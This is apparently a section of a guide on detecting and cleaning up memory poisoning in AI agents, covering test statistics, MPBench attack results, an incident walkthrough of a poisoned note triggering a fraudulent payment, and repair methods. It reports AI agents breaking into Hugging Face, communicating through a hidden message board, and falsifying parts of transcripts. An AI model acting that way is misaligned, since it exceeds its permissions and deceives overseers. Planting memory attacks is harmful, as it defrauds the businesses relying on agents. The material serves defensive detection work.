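Suppose a test runs each of 20 scenarios ten times, and a rule catches every run of 16 scenarios and no run of the other four. The rule has caught 160 of 200 runs, or 80%. But the repeats added no information about how the rule would do on a new scenario, so the sample size is 20.

The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a measured rate p from n independent cases, with z = 1.96:

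(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the detections catch 16 of 20 test scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 58% to 92%. If they catch all 20, the interval still extends down to 84%.

Usually the repeats of a scenario are similar but not identical. If r is the correlation between them, n scenarios with m repeats each are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

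independent runs. The table shows how much this matters for a measured rate of 80%:

| Test | Worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, identical repeats (r = 1) | 20 runs | 58–92% |
| 20 scenarios, 10 repeats each, r = 0.5 | 36 runs | 64–90% |
| 20 scenarios, 10 repeats each, wrongly counted as independent | 200 runs | 74–85% |
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 100 runs | 71–87% |

New scenarios are therefore worth more than extra repeats. They should differ in more than the supplier's name, or they are repeats too.

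To compare two versions of a rule, the team should apply both to the same recorded logs, so that variation in the agent's behavior between runs doesn't affect the result. If the new version catches 18 scenarios and the old one catches 16 of those, they differ on only two, which is too few to show an improvement.

### MPBench

A team doesn't have to invent every scenario. MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless examples. They cover four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory:

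- a text tells it to save something
- its standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant
- the framework summarises a long session
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill

The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. "Stored" is the share of cases in which the malicious content entered memory, and "used" is the share of those cases in which it affected a later session.

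| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
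| Harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Hermes saves more readily, and its framework puts stored memories into every new session. OpenClaw reads memory only when the model asks for it.

For a plausible false fact like the March note, multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of about 27% on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. On an agent like OpenClaw, 200 cases would produce about one harmful run, far too few to measure a payment alert. The team could instead save a copy of the store from the few runs in which the note got through, and start the later steps from that copy.

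MPBench also tested four filters for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs such as a command, but only 43% of those without. These filters read incoming text, so the results don't show how log-based rules would perform. The email, Slack and web cases also delivered the harmful text as a labelled block next to the request, which is simpler than a real mailbox.

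### Rules that stop firing

A rule can pass every test and fail a month later without an error message. If an update to the logging library drops the `origin` field, the rule on outside sources stops firing. A rule that looks for `make_payment` also stops firing if a developer renames the tool to `send_payment`. After a model update, the assistant might start paying several invoices in one call, with the account numbers in a list that the rule doesn't read.

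When a rule raises no alerts, it may be broken or there may be nothing to detect. If a rule normally raises one alert a day at random times, there is only a 5% chance of three days without an alert, so someone should check it when that happens. For a rule that averages one alert a month, it takes three months without an alert to provide the same evidence.

Three checks find the problem sooner:

- **Recorded events.** Every night, software feeds the logs of a known attack through the live rule, which must raise an alert. The input never changes, so a missing alert means that the rule or the alert system has broken.
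- **A planted attack.** A test copy of the assistant processes a false email about an invented supplier and sends its logs through the normal route. This also tests the agent and the logging. The assistant may refuse to make the payment, so the check should count only runs in which it tried.
- **Field counts.** Software counts how many records of each type arrive and what share contain each field that a rule needs. If `origin` is missing from 2% of write records, that deserves an alert of its own.

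The team should test these checks as well, by deleting a field or renaming a tool in a copy of the logs.

*Detection Testing & Validation*, an online guide to using AI in detection engineering, warns against tests that only restate the rule. A test for the `make_payment` rule would be useless if someone wrote a log line containing `make_payment` and checked that the rule matched it. The line should come from an actual run of the current assistant. The guide also warns that tests without an owner break and everyone then ignores them, so each test needs a named owner.

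Running every test after every change would be slow. This is a reasonable minimum:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model build, standing instructions or sampling settings | The payment step of every scenario with repeats, the baseline, and the calibration of thresholds |
| A new, renamed or altered tool | A live run of each scenario that uses the tool, and the rules that name it |
| Memory product, retrieval limit or method of summarising | Whole scenarios from the email onwards, and the search for unlogged reads |
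| Logging library or log storage | The field counts and one planted attack for each rule |
| A rule or threshold | All recorded attacks, harmless runs and past false alarms |
| Supplier records or approval log | One known and one unknown account for each rule that consults them |

### Alerts that nobody connected

An alert also fails if nobody understands it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier signs:

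| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to an evaluation and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline. |
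| 7 July | The evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity, and links it to the break-in a day later. |

The discovery came 22 days after the alert of 27 June and eight days after the break-in began. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although some staff had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

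The message board worked much like shared memory, since one agent left text that others read in later runs. Agents first wrote their messages in files and later in folder names. A log of the official memory store would have contained none of these messages. A team should list every place where its agents can both write and read, including file shares and ticket systems, and treat each one as a memory store. The record of an alert should name any such place involved, so that the next responder can find the earlier alert.

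The evidence was also hard to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had to reconstruct the times of messages, and its data was missing a small part of the activity. Because there was so much text, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

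Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. An agent's transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did unless it matches a log outside the agent's control.

### The alert of 24 March

The payment goes out at 09:02:44. At 09:03, the rule that compares accounts with the supplier records raises an alert, and an analyst opens it at 09:15. She asks the bank to recall the 4,180 euros and blocks further payments to that account. She can take both steps first because neither destroys evidence.

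Next she copies the memory store, its search index and the related logs to a place the assistant can't reach, because the assistant completes about seven runs a minute and any of them could change the store. She includes the index because a later replay without it might retrieve different notes.

The logs link the payment to `note-8812`, which came from the email of 3 March. A search finds no other entries from that email or its sender.

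The read records show that the note reached the model in nine runs. In one, the assistant made the payment. In seven, clerks asked about invoices and the assistant paid nothing. In the ninth, a clerk asked for the supplier's bank details and received the thief's account number. Someone has to warn that clerk that the number is wrong, because the clerk could otherwise pay the thief by hand.

The write records also list `note-8812` as the parent of `note-9127`, a summary the framework saved after the payment, which describes the payment as going to the supplier's new account. If the analyst removed only the original note, the summary could lead the assistant to pay the same account again next month.

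At 09:50 she quarantines both entries, so they stay in storage but no search returns them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining an entry and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can erase the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. Runs already in progress may still have a note in their input, so she holds their payments until they finish.

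`note-8812` has no earlier version, so restoring the clean state means removing it. If the assistant had overwritten an older note, she would restore the last version from before 3 March. Finally, she searches the payment service for the thief's account and checks every payment made by runs that read either entry. She finds only the one fraudulent payment.

### Restoring memory without new damage

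Help Net Security reports that OWASP's Agent Memory Guard can save snapshots of a memory store and restore one later. Restoring is quick, but it removes everything saved since the snapshot. If the assistant saves one note per run, going back to 2 March would discard about 210,000 notes to remove two.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment or regain a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any way to roll back. Before the assistant resumes, it should get the list of completed payments from the payment service, not from its restored memory.

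Removing single entries keeps more of the store but can miss copies. Among sessions that retrieved poison in MemoryDojo's tests with optimised attacks, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one entry written or altered after the original attack, depending on the memory system.

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is risky. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general request to repair their memory. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they remove it and also keep the required harmless memories. The rate of complete repairs ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 combinations. Chen and colleagues ran each case once.

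Tracing dependencies works better than resetting the whole memory, at least when the records are complete. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on 150 constructed failures in which the faulty entries were already known. Resetting the whole memory led to a correct answer in 40.7% of cases. Following the recorded links from each faulty entry and redoing only the steps that affected the answer did so in 85.3%.

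But 26.6% of those repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the request with the cleaned store. Redoing nearly every step reduced the failure rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The analyst should therefore replay the clerk's request several times against simulated tools before closing the case. Wang and colleagues also point out that repairing memory cannot undo an outside effect such as a payment.

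A company can rehearse the cleanup in advance. PurgeBench, a test described in *memorywire* (2026), puts 30 poisoned entries into a store and scores the recovery:

score = harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. When the developers used Agent Memory Guard's content detectors to choose what to remove, the score was 0.036 out of 1, because those detectors don't check for plausible false facts. Choosing by records of each entry's origin worked best. The developers also make the memory format that supplies those records, so an independent test would be useful.

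### Finding poisoned entries without lineage

Some companies will discover a wrong payment and have no record of where their agents' memories came from. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation. It needs the memory store, some examples of harmful behaviour and a way to replay them.

MemAudit gives each entry two scores. The influence score measures how much less harm occurs when the agent repeats the task without that entry. The contradiction score measures how strongly the entry conflicts with others on similar subjects, as judged by a small language model. After putting the two on a common scale, MemAudit combines them:

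suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × contradiction

It ranks all entries and removes the highest-ranked ones. The March note would probably score high on both, as long as another note contained the supplier's real account.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary queries. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to zero on multiple-choice questions and from 83.3% to zero in online shopping. Removing the same number of entries at random left it at 74% and 87.3%. Using influence alone left it at 32% and 48.3%, so adding the contradiction score helped considerably.

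The method fails when too many entries are poisoned. On the multiple-choice questions, it removed the threat when 20% of entries were poisoned, but 60% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded when 25% were. In the shopping test, it failed somewhere between 15% and 24%. At these levels, the poisoned entries support one another. Removing one changes little, and they no longer stand out as contradictions, so the store needs a rollback.

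The perfect scores are open to doubt. They depend heavily on the 0.6 weight, and at 0.4 or 0.8, about a third of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. For DeepSeek, the paper reports that 10% of attacks still succeeded in its main results, but a later table gives zero for the same share of poison. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an adapted version of MemAudit removed only 31.1% of the known faulty entries, though many of those entries were outdated notes or bad summaries, not attacks. MemAudit is a reasonable way to find suspicious entries, but a person should check them against company records before removing anything.

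### Figures to follow over time

| Figure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by scenario | Latest full test, with its interval, separately for each type of memory problem | One type falls while the average stays the same |
| Precision | Share of examined alerts that were real | Analysts close alerts faster as precision drops |
| Missed cases | Harmful runs that suppliers, auditors or customers reported first | Any case that no rule flagged |
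| Delay | Time from write to alert, from harmful action to alert, and from alert to quarantine | The longest case grows, even if the median doesn't |
| Working rules | Share of rules whose latest recorded and planted tests raised an alert | Anything below 100% |
| Recurrence | Share of repaired cases that fail again on replay | The same note or a copy returns |

In the March case, the alert came 21 days after the write and less than a minute after the payment, and the quarantine came 47 minutes after the alert. The team still needs a working alert on the write, but it could miss that need if it looked only at how quickly it responded after the payment.

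Real incidents are usually too few to show a trend. If a company has three in one quarter and one in the next, chance can easily explain the drop. The planted tests provide more data, but the team should add new scenarios regularly, including one for every missed case. It should also keep the old scenarios and report results for the old and new sets separately. Otherwise, if the new scenarios are harder, the detection rate will fall and the detector will seem to have got worse.
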